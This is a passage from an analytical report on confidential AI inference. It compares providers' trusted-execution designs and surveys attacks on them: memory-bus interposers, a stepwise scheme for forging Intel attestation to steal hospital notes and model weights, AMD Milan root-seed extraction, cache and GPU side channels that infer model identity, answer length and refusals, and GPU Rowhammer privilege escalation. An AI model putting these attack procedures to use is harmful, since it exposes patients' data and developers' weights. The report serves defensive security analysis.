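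Not every AI chip has a confidential mode, so Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* instead describes a design that runs a small program, the loader, in its own virtual machine. The loader decrypts prompts and weights, passes them to the AI chip and encrypts the results. Most of the serving software stays outside and handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without putting the prompts or weights at risk. A separate server that turns prompts into tokens also has access to the unencrypted text, but the post does not cover that server's security.

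The loader is less isolated than the TEEs in the other designs. Anthropic says the features needed to share encrypted memory with an AI chip are not yet well established. Until they are, Anthropic relies on the cloud company to secure the hypervisor and the building. The TPM that attests the loader does not hide the loader's memory, so the hospital would still have to trust the cloud company with this version.

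Anthropic calls the design a sketch, and its later products took a different approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was keeping data for 30 days from business customers who used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic announced a scheme in September that stores this data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. The scheme gives customers control over stored data, but it does not by itself prevent Anthropic's servers from reading a prompt while the model runs.

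| Service | Hardware | What the attestation covers | What outsiders can inspect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan | The server's software; on Google Cloud, the host's software too | Software images, some source code, a virtual research lab | In general use since 2024; Google Cloud version in preview from summer 2026 |
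| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Virtual machine, applications, models and system prompts; the virtual machine checks the GPU | Program files, for eligible researchers; weights and system prompts stay private | In general use in WhatsApp since 2025 |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, TPUs and Titan | Front end, checked by the phone; other servers, checked by Google | Hashes of programs and a summary of an outside audit | In general use since November 2025 |
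| Cohere Model Vault | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs | Processor, GPU, virtual machine and applications, checked by Intel's service | Build process and application images, according to Cohere; vendors' firmware is closed | On sale since September 2026 |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not named in launch reports | Not specified in launch reports | Not specified in launch reports | Alpha test with a small group of customers |
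| Anthropic's design | A separate virtual machine with a TPM | Start-up process, loader and debugging settings | The published design | Proposal |

Of the six services in the table, only Cohere's was on general sale to businesses. Apple's, Meta's and Google's work through their own devices and apps, so a hospital cannot simply connect its records system to them.

### When the provider changes the code

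All these services need regular software updates. Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week, and each new image has a new hash that users' phones must accept. If the provider alone decides which hashes are acceptable, it could approve a version that copies prompts, and the attestation would still succeed.

For its original service, Apple makes the chips, writes the software and approves each version. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple could therefore, in principle, sign a false report about what its servers are running.

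Apple has opened its Private Cloud Compute service to public inspection. It promised, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), to publish the software image of every production build and list it in a tamper-proof log, and to make its devices refuse any server running unlisted software. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also released the source code of some important components and offered rewards starting at $50,000 for finding flaws. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes a virtual lab where researchers can test Apple's claims.

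The Google Cloud version reduces the dependence on Apple's keys. Any component that could leak user data if compromised must have its software attested through roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Forging an attestation report would therefore require more than one company to cooperate or be compromised. The second vendor can expose a false report, but it cannot block a bad update because Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

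Meta uses a similar method with its Cloudflare log, but users' phones may accept program files before researchers can get them. When an update contains a security fix that a supplier wants kept confidential, Meta may withhold the files, typically for up to 90 days. A base image expires within weeks, so Meta could put one into service and retire it before any outside researcher had read it.

Another gap is that Meta does not publish its system prompts, the instructions for how the models should behave. A changed prompt cannot open a new connection out of the TEE, but it could make the model put more of a conversation into its web searches without changing the published program files. A user who read the search queries in the app might notice. Outside auditors can examine such material under contract, as NCC Group (2025) did with the system prompt templates for WhatsApp's message summaries,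 but their findings apply only to the versions they saw.

Meta, Apple and Google also try to prevent an attacker from targeting a single user. They route requests anonymously, so a provider that wanted to read one person's messages would have to run a malicious version of its software on many servers and expose it to many users, any of whom might record the evidence. WhatsApp users can turn on reports that save the attestation of every TEE that handled their data. The setting is off by default, so collecting this evidence depends on the few users who turn it on.

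Google offers weaker protection against a change in its code. It publishes the hash of each application program before using it, which shows that something has changed but not what. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on an open alternative to Apple's design, says Google's assurances are hard to verify because the source code is closed and no program files are available. Google let an outside auditor examine its code and plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until it does, people outside Google and its auditors cannot tell whether a new version still provides the same protections as the old one.

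Cohere says its build process is reproducible and its application images are open source, so a customer could compare two versions line by line. But when the service launched, Kerner reported that Cohere was still planning to open up the full serving software. Even with Intel as the verifier, an approved program can still be a bad one. Customers on dedicated machines also lose the protection of being anonymous among other users, because Cohere knows whose data each vault holds. Each customer therefore has to compare its own vault's measurements with the public build.

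Anthropic has the most direct remedy, but it is still only an idea. Its current design requires several engineers to review code before a company server signs it, which protects the weights from one dishonest employee but does not protect users from a decision by the company. Anthropic is therefore exploring key servers run by other parties, which would check the code themselves. If the hospital's own auditor held the key, new software could not decrypt any notes until the auditor approved it. This arrangement could block a bad update, whereas the other services' public records help people discover one. It would also delay urgent security fixes while the auditor read them.

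OpenAI has not yet explained how customers will examine its updates. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems.

Publishing code helps only if competent people keep reading it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a small company, teemoon, that has reviewed every one of the dozens of software images released since July by NEAR AI, a smaller private inference provider. In August the reviewers noted that certain control functions had no password, but they missed two other flaws that let an attacker use those functions in November. Miller found that such software had received only one professional audit, in 2025, and that volunteers did most of the checking.

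The program that checks the attestation can change too. Meta writes the WhatsApp app, which contains the list of trusted keys and the rules for accepting a server. An update that weakened those rules would defeat the server's protections without altering the server. The hospital is better placed than a phone user because it can run its own checking software and accept only a version of the server software that its expert has reviewed. If the provider stops running that version, the hospital must approve the new one or go without the service.

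## Attacks with physical access to the server

Memory encryption in server processors protects against an attacker who sees each ciphertext once, but not against one who can keep observing ciphertexts over time. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that exploit this weakness: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer placed between the processor and a memory module.

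This approach used to be expensive. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could learn an enclave's secrets from the memory addresses it used, which cross the wires unencrypted. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites a cost of about $170,000 for that kind of equipment and adds that companies relying on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as costly laboratory work. The equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail cost under $1,000, and the device for Battering RAM cost under 50 euros.

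### Watching the traffic

A passive interposer only records the traffic, and the attacker matches repeated ciphertexts to known values. A patient's note is a poor target because each block could contain almost any text. Signing keys are easier targets because programs often handle the secret numbers behind a signature in small pieces.

The program signs data by combining its private key with a secret number that it uses only once. It processes that number a few bits at a time, looking up a precomputed value in a small table for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the program filled the table, then watched which entry the program used at each step.

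Suppose the table lists the ciphertexts of the pieces 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 8, 5, 1 and 6. If the interposer records 1, 8 and 6, the secret number consists of the pieces 2, 0 and 3. Anyone who has this number and the signature can calculate the private key. The researchers obtained Intel's key from a single signing operation.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. One reason is that the interposer covers only one of the server's many memory channels, and the operating system controls where data goes. This is a serious obstacle for a burglar but not for the cloud company, which already runs the operating system.

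AMD's ciphertext hiding does not prevent the attack, because it works only against the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD's Zen 5 processors, which support ciphertext hiding. The library's code was "constant-time", meaning that its running time does not depend on the key, which is a standard defence against timing attacks but does not make the ciphertext vary.

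### Making two addresses share one location

An active interposer changes where data goes. Battering RAM uses one to create an alias, a second address that maps to the same physical location as a protected address but bypasses the ownership check. The attacker can then copy the ciphertext stored there or replace it with an older copy.

Server SGX uses one key for all enclaves, so an old encrypted copy of a page still decrypts at its original address after the page has passed to a different enclave, including one the attacker controls. According to Intel (2025), Battering RAM gave its developers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

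*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on a different attack, says the interposer evaded the kind of alias check that firmware runs at start-up. The check runs only once, so the device can behave normally until the check is over. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says Intel and AMD had introduced software fixes after the same researchers' BadRAM attack in 2024, but the underlying hardware remained exposed.

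### What the three attacks achieved

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | SGX signing key | Read and write access to SGX memory | Signing key for SGX and TDX; OpenSSL keys on AMD |

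Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, extends the list of affected processors to the fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

WireTap and TEE.fail would each fit into a routine maintenance visit. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Schneier's page describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

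The Intel servers in the TEE.fail tests had "UpToDate" status, the highest rating in Intel's attestation system, so a hospital that insisted on the latest firmware would have accepted them. According to the Ritual analysis, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it also passed with that rating.

One compromised machine can expose a whole system if many machines share a secret. WireTap used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that hides its data in SGX enclaves, and received the seed on which the network's encryption depends. TEE.fail took a private key from the network's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. This second attack did not target Intel's signing software, so Intel could not solve the problem by hardening that software alone.

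### From one stolen key to an unprotected GPU

Intel's attestation depends on a chain of signatures, which Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe. Each server has a provisioning certification key, and Intel issues a certificate for it. An Intel enclave uses this key to approve a second key, which signs the reports:

Intel's certificate → certification key → report-signing key → report

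SGX and TDX both use this chain. Someone who steals the certification key can create a report-signing key on an ordinary computer, approve it and sign any report they like.

Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's notes and can answer the hospital's connection because they run the rented server or can divert the traffic.

1. The attacker extracts the certification key from any suitable Intel server they can open, perhaps one they own.
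2. They set up another computer with no TEE and with a GPU whose confidential mode is off. It runs a copy of the serving software that saves every note.
3. When the hospital connects, the attacker writes a report containing the hospital's nonce, the attacker's own public key and the measurement the hospital expects. They sign it with the key they created.
4. They obtain a genuine report from a GPU in confidential mode in a different computer and present it as evidence about their own.
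5. The hospital's software finds valid signatures from Intel and NVIDIA and the right measurements, and accepts the machine.
6. The hospital encrypts the notes for the attacker's key. The attacker decrypts them in ordinary memory and sends them to the unprotected GPU.

In this example, NVIDIA's signing key is still secret and the GPU report is true, but the report describes a GPU somewhere else. The hospital normally relies on the processor's report to know that a measured program has checked the GPU. Once premise 1 is false for the processor, the hospital has no reliable evidence about the GPU either.

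Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. They attacked a programming notebook service and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

The developer could lose more than the hospital. A key broker that accepts the forged report will release the key that decrypts the model's weights. If Intel later revokes the stolen key's certificate, the hospital can stop sending notes, but the attacker still has the weights.

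The AMD result is less severe in this respect. Chuang and colleagues read secrets inside a virtual machine on AMD but did not forge its hardware report, which breaks premise 2 for the machine with the interposer. Sakurai explains that an interposer can expose the attestation key on processors that keep it in main memory, such as Intel's. A stolen Intel key breaks premise 1 for anyone who accepts reports signed with it.

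### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD say these attacks fall outside the protection they offer. Intel therefore did not plan to issue CVEs (entries in the public register of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept its position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

This exclusion predates the attacks. Intel published the limits of its server encryption in 2021, and AMD points to an existing technical paper on SEV-SNP. But the Confidential Computing Consortium counts monitoring the wiring between chips among the basic physical attacks that a TEE should withstand, and these processors do not meet that standard.

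The exclusion also undermines the common promise that customers do not have to trust the operator, since the hardware does not protect the hospital's notes if the cloud company opens the server or fails to stop an employee from doing so. Intel advises customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", which for the hospital means judging the cloud company's buildings, staff and honesty.

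The exclusion matters less in a large, well-run data centre. The Ritual analysis describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. Installing an interposer there would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. A small hosting company may have much weaker controls. On a blockchain that accepts any machine with a valid report, the operator could be a stranger with a server at home, so the customer can't rely on physical protection.

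A government could also compel a cloud company to cooperate. The Ritual analysis suggests that the US government might use national security letters, which are secret demands for records, to get customers' data from a cloud company and signing keys from a chip maker, though it calls the part about chip makers speculative. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. US law limits them to records such as subscriber and billing details, so the analysis probably overstates their reach. Other legal orders can require companies to hand over more, and the hospital might never learn of such an order.

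The same analysis quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze calls the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary "a bad one", and thinks confidential computing should instead make it too technically difficult for anyone to force a provider to disclose customer data. This goal is closer to what current servers offer, but it is weaker than the protection many customers think they are buying.

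### Encryption that changes with every write

A lasting fix would encrypt the same data differently each time the processor writes it, as the original SGX did. Sakurai notes that this version resisted the new class of attack but that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

Such encryption needs a fresh value for every write, and the processor has to store that value to decrypt the data later. If each 64-byte line of memory needed an 8-byte counter, a server with 1 terabyte of protected memory would use 125 gigabytes for counters alone. To stop an attacker from resetting the counters to earlier values, it would also need something like the tree of check values that Intel dropped from its server chips.

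Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that is both secure and scalable. Any solution will require new processors, because Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, cannot alter the encryption engine. Existing servers will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

In the meantime, mixing fresh random data into each write can protect the most valuable secrets, but every program that handles a key would have to do it, including libraries such as OpenSSL that the developer did not write.

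Intel suggests its integrity mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode's check value depends on the address, so it can catch ciphertext that an attacker has moved. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, but does not list it for the third-generation chips whose protections Battering RAM broke. The mode does not stop passive observation or replay, and the security company Fortanix separately reported a possible replay attack to Intel.

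### Evidence of the machine's location

Other remedies leave the hardware unchanged and try to verify that the server is in a safe place. An ordinary attestation report does not include the server's location. According to the Ritual analysis, anyone could run Google's published start-up firmware on their own TDX machine and get a report that looked just like one from a Google data centre.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" to mean any cryptographic proof that a protected workload is running on hardware in a known provider's facility. Several systems now attempt to provide such proof.

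| System | Evidence | Who supplies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | Measurements from a TPM that match those of the virtual machine | The cloud company certifies the TPM | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | A signed statement about the processor's identifier | The machine's owner | Part of Intel's attestation software |
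| Google's provenance check | A public registry of processor identifiers | Google | Available for TDX |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A registry of machines whose location members have checked | The alliance | First machines checked in 2025 |

Most of these systems use an identifier unique to each processor. On Intel servers, the certificate for the certification key includes this identifier, so an attacker who steals the key cannot change the identifier without invalidating Intel's signature. If the key came from a server in someone's garage, every report forged with it identifies that server's processor. A hospital that accepts only processors on a provider's list would reject the forged report in step 5 of the attack.

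Google's version is simple to use. Flashbots, which runs TEE-based services for the Ethereum blockchain, has added it to its verification software. The software takes the identifier from the certificate and looks it up in Google's registry with a single request. Google's version works only for Google's machines, whereas any hosting company can adopt Intel's system.

Besides checking the identifier, DCEA compares measurements from the confidential virtual machine with those from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. When a customer rents a whole physical server, DCEA can also check the hypervisor, which Intel's system does not cover. Its drawbacks are complexity and speed. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed statement from a hardware TPM and 300 milliseconds from a virtual one. DCEA does not yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which has no equivalent of TDX's registers for measuring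 software after launch. AMD has a partial alternative, a signing key tied to a particular cloud company.

All these systems again require trust in the operator. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as a "mutually trusted third party" because the damage to its reputation from a physical attack would outweigh any gain. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that a dishonest operator could move an approved machine to an uncontrolled location, where it would keep passing the check until the approval expired or the provider updated its records. An operator could also attach the interposer without moving the machine, in which case the identifier would be correct and the stolen key would belong to an approved processor.

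The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to reduce this dependence by involving several organisations. zkVerify (2025), one of its members, describes a first ceremony in which members checked five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. Sakurai says new entries require a majority vote, so a hosting company cannot add a machine on its own. But members can confirm only where a machine was when they checked it. The hospital also has to trust the members. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Secret Network, Phala and Flashbots among them, all of which depend on TEEs for their own products.

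Sending the notes to several providers would make a leak more likely, because they could leak from any operator that receives them. As the Ritual analysis points out, running the same program with several operators does help detect wrong answers, because one honest operator can expose a discrepancy.

### An organisation's signature

Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation endorse its own machines. The organisation reads the processor's identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker, puts it in a certificate and signs the certificate with its own key. Later, the hospital's software performs the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier and TEE type in the report match those in the certificate.

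The prototype works with SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and, in emulation, Arm CCA. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. An organisation can revoke a certificate immediately if it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

The certificate shows who claims to manage the machine, but it doesn't prove that nobody has opened it. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. The hospital therefore has to trust the cloud company if that company signs the certificate. A hospital that signs certificates for servers in its own building doesn't need to trust a cloud company with the notes, but the developer then has to trust the hospital not to extract the weights.

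Servers can also arrive compromised. An attacker might extract a server's key, sell the server, and then use the key after the new owner has endorsed the server. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's identity when the server is first installed. Intel's newer identifier changes after such a reset, so endorsements of the old identity no longer apply.

Guards and location checks do little to stop an attacker who can steal the key without entering the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys.

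## Attacks through software and side channels

An interposer attack requires someone to open the server. Other attacks need only software, run by a host administrator or sometimes by an ordinary customer. A flaw in the chip's security firmware can expose the keys that attestation depends on. A side channel, an unintended signal such as timing, can leak data even when the isolation works as designed. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change, including bits that control access permissions.

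### Extracting the root secret of AMD's Milan processors

Milan is AMD's code name for its third-generation EPYC server processors, the first with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, released in May 2026, shows how someone who controls the host can extract a Milan chip's root seed, the secret behind its signing keys, without physical access to the machine.

Each chip stores a 256-bit root seed in its fuses. AMD derives a different secret from it for each firmware version, numbered from 0 to 255. In simplified form:

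S(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Version 7 receives the seed after 248 hashes. It can hash that value again to get version 6's secret, but it cannot reverse a hash to get version 8's. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore gets only old keys, and a hospital that insists on a newer version will reject reports signed with them. Earlier versions of SEV had a single fixed key, so an attacker could load old firmware, steal the key and forge reports for any version.

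The first stage of the attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor. Milan's permanent start-up code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result. Every Milan chip uses the same key to protect the decryption key, so anyone who extracts this shared key from one chip can substitute a false decryption key on all of them. The firmware then decrypts to garbage. The attacker tries false keys until the first four bytes form a jump instruction, which takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, or a few minutes on average. The jump leads to code the attacker planted in a fake bootloader, which the start-up code copied into memory and rejected but did not erase.

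This stage alone yields only the secret for the lowest firmware version. The second stage, BadFuse, gets the root seed. The hardware stops software from reading the seed's fuses after start-up, but not from writing to them. Writing can change a 0 to a 1 permanently and has no effect on a 1. The attacker writes to one fuse, restarts the server and checks whether the signing key has changed. With a four-bit seed, the results might be:

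| Fuse written | Signing key after restart | Original bit |
|---|---|---|
| First | Different | 0 |
| Second | Same | 1 |
| Third | Same | 1 |
| Fourth | Different | 0 |

In this example, the original seed was 0110. Recovering a real seed takes 256 restarts. By the end, every fuse holds a 1, but the attacker knows the original seed, and AMD's certificates remain valid for the keys derived from it. The chip has error checks that could have made this much harder, but AMD left them disabled for these fuses.

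A quicker method is to write the hash of the attacker's public key into another set of fuses. The chip then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed and labelled version 255, and gives that firmware the unhashed root seed.

The researchers tested the attack on an EPYC 7413. They replaced the firmware through the server's management controller, which administrators use for maintenance.

### Why a patch cannot restore trust

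An attacker who has the root seed can derive the signing key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not released. Updates cannot change the chip's secret, so if AMD published a fix as version 20, the attacker could hash the seed 235 times and sign reports that list the fix as installed.

AMD told the researchers in April that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack mitigated in 2021 and says that newer firmware prevents it. The newer firmware only helps while it stays installed, and confidential computing assumes a hostile host, which can reinstall the old firmware because Milan's start-up code still accepts it. The 2021 fix worked because old firmware gave access only to old keys. BadFuse removes that protection, so AMD's reply does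 not address the new attack.

AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. The researchers demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan.

The hospital's safest response is to refuse reports from Milan processors. AMD's certificates distinguish Milan from later generations, and an attacker with a Milan seed cannot forge AMD's signature on a certificate for a newer chip. Refusing Milan reports could be expensive if the hospital's cloud company still has many Milan servers.

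A list of approved processors helps less, because it would exclude an attacker who extracted a seed from their own server but not an administrator at the cloud company who extracted one from an approved server. Revocation again depends on AMD learning of the theft. The signing key that AMD can tie to a particular cloud company is no safer, because it reaches the chip through a channel that the chip's own key protects.

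### Watching a confidential virtual machine from outside

Allaqband and colleagues divide indirect leaks from a TEE into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, a secret remains in a shared part of the hardware, such as a register, where other software can read it. In a timing channel, the attacker infers the secret from how long operations take. Timing leaks commonly come from processor caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data.

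Suppose the hospital's program looks up a patient's diagnosis in a table, so that the address it reads depends on the diagnosis. A hostile host could proceed as follows:

1. It fills part of a shared cache with its own data.
2. It lets the confidential virtual machine run briefly.
3. It reads its own data again and times each access.
4. A slow access shows that the virtual machine displaced that piece of data, which narrows down the table entry it used.

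The host never reads the patient's record, so the ownership checks have nothing to block.

Such measurements are hard to interpret if the virtual machine runs thousands of instructions between them. The hypervisor can avoid this because it controls the timers that interrupt the guest. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes SEV-Step, a tool that uses these timers to stop an SEV-SNP guest after every instruction, so the host can observe the effect of each one separately.

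Researchers have also extracted secrets from AMD guests using performance counters, power readings and repeated ciphertexts. AMD's recent processors can hide the ciphertexts and the guest's performance counters from the host, but these protections do not prevent stepping or cache timing. In two other attacks, Heckler and WeSee, the host injects interrupts that trigger harmful behaviour in the guest's operating system. Separating privilege levels within the guest can limit such attacks.

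These demonstrations concern AMD, but the same approach is possible in principle against TDX, because a TDX hypervisor also controls when a guest runs and the guest shares some of the processor's caches with other software. Apple does not rely on TDX alone to stop such attacks.

Constant-time code can resist these attacks if its memory addresses also don't depend on secrets, but writing a whole AI service this way would be difficult. A model's matrix multiplications follow much the same pattern whatever the note contains, but splitting the note into tokens and deciding when to end the summary both depend on the text.

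### Leaks between partitions of one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into partitions with separate processing units and memory, so that several customers can share it. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak between partitions on the GH200, which combines an Arm-based processor with a Hopper GPU.

The GPU in a GH200 can use data directly from the processor's memory. To save time, hardware counters track how often it does so, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the data, 64 kilobytes at a time, into the GPU's own memory. All partitions share a limited set of counters. An attacker in one partition can use this to observe another:

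1. The attacker accesses a piece of their own data 254 times, two short of the threshold.
2. They wait while the victim's program runs.
3. They access the data twice more.
4. If the data moves, the counter has kept its value. If it doesn't, the victim's activity has taken over the counter.

The researchers repeated this across eight groups of counters for 50 seconds and could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy. They had modified the programs to use the kind of memory these counters track, so unmodified programs might be harder to tell apart.

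A second leak affects more programs. The partitions also share a driver, so one customer's activity delays the driver's response to another. The researchers used these delays to identify which language model a victim was running, with around 90% accuracy or more. Accuracy fell to 72% across 20 models when they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. That test used only 20 prompts and assumed that the model handled one request at a time.

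NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the attack does not reveal the text of a note, but its documentation presents MIG as strong, hardware-enforced isolation, and a shared set of counters does not provide that.

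The researchers did not demonstrate the attack in GPU confidential mode, which requires an Intel or AMD processor and so is not available on the Arm-based GH200. The customers in their demonstration shared a driver and were separated by containers, a lighter form of separation than virtual machines. In confidential mode, each confidential virtual machine has its own driver, which should prevent the second leak in that form. A hospital that rents whole GPUs also does not share them with customers in other partitions.

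### Leaks between separate GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU can still share other parts of the server with other customers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrates spying on one GPU from another in the same server. Both GPUs access the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly reads their own data from main memory and measures the delay, which grows when the other GPU is busy writing there.

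Most of the delay comes from the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the parts of main memory that a device can access. The IOMMU looks up each page a GPU uses, so a victim that writes to many pages causes more lookups and more delay. With the write rate held at 4 gigabytes per second, spreading the writes over a large area of memory instead of a small one slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds.

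A language model that continually writes to main memory while generating an answer keeps the delay high until it finishes, so the attacker can estimate the answer's length from how long the slowdown lasts. In tests on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When a model's refusals were shorter than its normal answers, the attacker could also tell whether it had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for refusals and normal answers) of up to 95.5%.

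These figures describe favourable conditions. The full procedure worked on only about two-thirds of newly started victim programs. It also requires a steady flow of data from the GPU to main memory, as happens when a model is too large for the GPU and some of its data is stored outside it. When vLLM ran with the LMCache add-on, it sent data in short bursts and did not leak enough for the attack to work.

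Song and colleagues demonstrated the leak between processes, containers and user accounts, not between virtual machines in GPU confidential mode. Encryption would not hide the timing, but confidential mode does change the traffic because data passes through a staging buffer. If the GPU kept reusing a small buffer, it would access fewer pages and might produce a weaker signal, but this would have to be tested.

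Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal. On a server with two processors, activity on the other processor's controller changed the attacker's read times by less than a nanosecond, compared with hundreds of nanoseconds on the same controller. Another defence is for the victim to access the same number of memory pages whatever it is doing. Turning off the IOMMU also removed the signal, but would be a poor defence because the IOMMU stops a compromised GPU from accessing the rest of main memory.

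### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Each time a program accesses a row, a little charge can leak from cells in adjacent rows. A Rowhammer attack accesses the same rows so rapidly that a bit in an adjacent row flips before the chip can refresh its charge.

In 2025, GPUHammer caused the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000, and used them to make AI models less accurate. Three attacks published in April 2026 used such flips to take control of whole machines.

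*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targets page tables, which the GPU keeps in its own memory. Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 12, or 1100 in binary. If Rowhammer flips the last bit, the entry points to page 13, or 1101. The attacker repeats the process until an altered entry points to a page of their own data. If page 13 is such a page, they free it and get the driver to place another of their page tables there. They can now edit that table through the altered entry and give themselves access to any page in the GPU's memory.

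From an ordinary user account, the researchers stole encryption keys and a language model's weights from other programs on the GPU. By changing one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, they cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. They then gained full administrator rights on the host through NVIDIA's driver, which did not check some of the data it received from the GPU. A false item count made the driver write past the intended area of memory. The attack worked even with the IOMMU on.

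GDDRHammer and GeForge also gave the attacker control of the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default BIOS setting. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. Researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and found most vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory.

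All three attacks failed when the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was on. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair small errors. On these cards it takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, defeated that defence in September. Earlier attacks had spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to distract the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to its target, and produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best earlier attack, GDDRHammer, had produced 758. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to overwhelm the code, which probably covers 16 bytes at a time:

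| Flipped bits in 16 bytes | What the GPU does |
|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error |
| Two | Detects the error and stops its programs |
| Three or more | May "correct" the data wrongly and continue |

The researchers found one usable triple bit flip on an A6000 with ECC on, and used it to gain administrator rights on the host while the IOMMU was on. Double bit flips also worked when the IOMMU was off. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting an error, but the researchers needed less than one millisecond to change their account's privileges. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

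### Why data-centre GPUs differ

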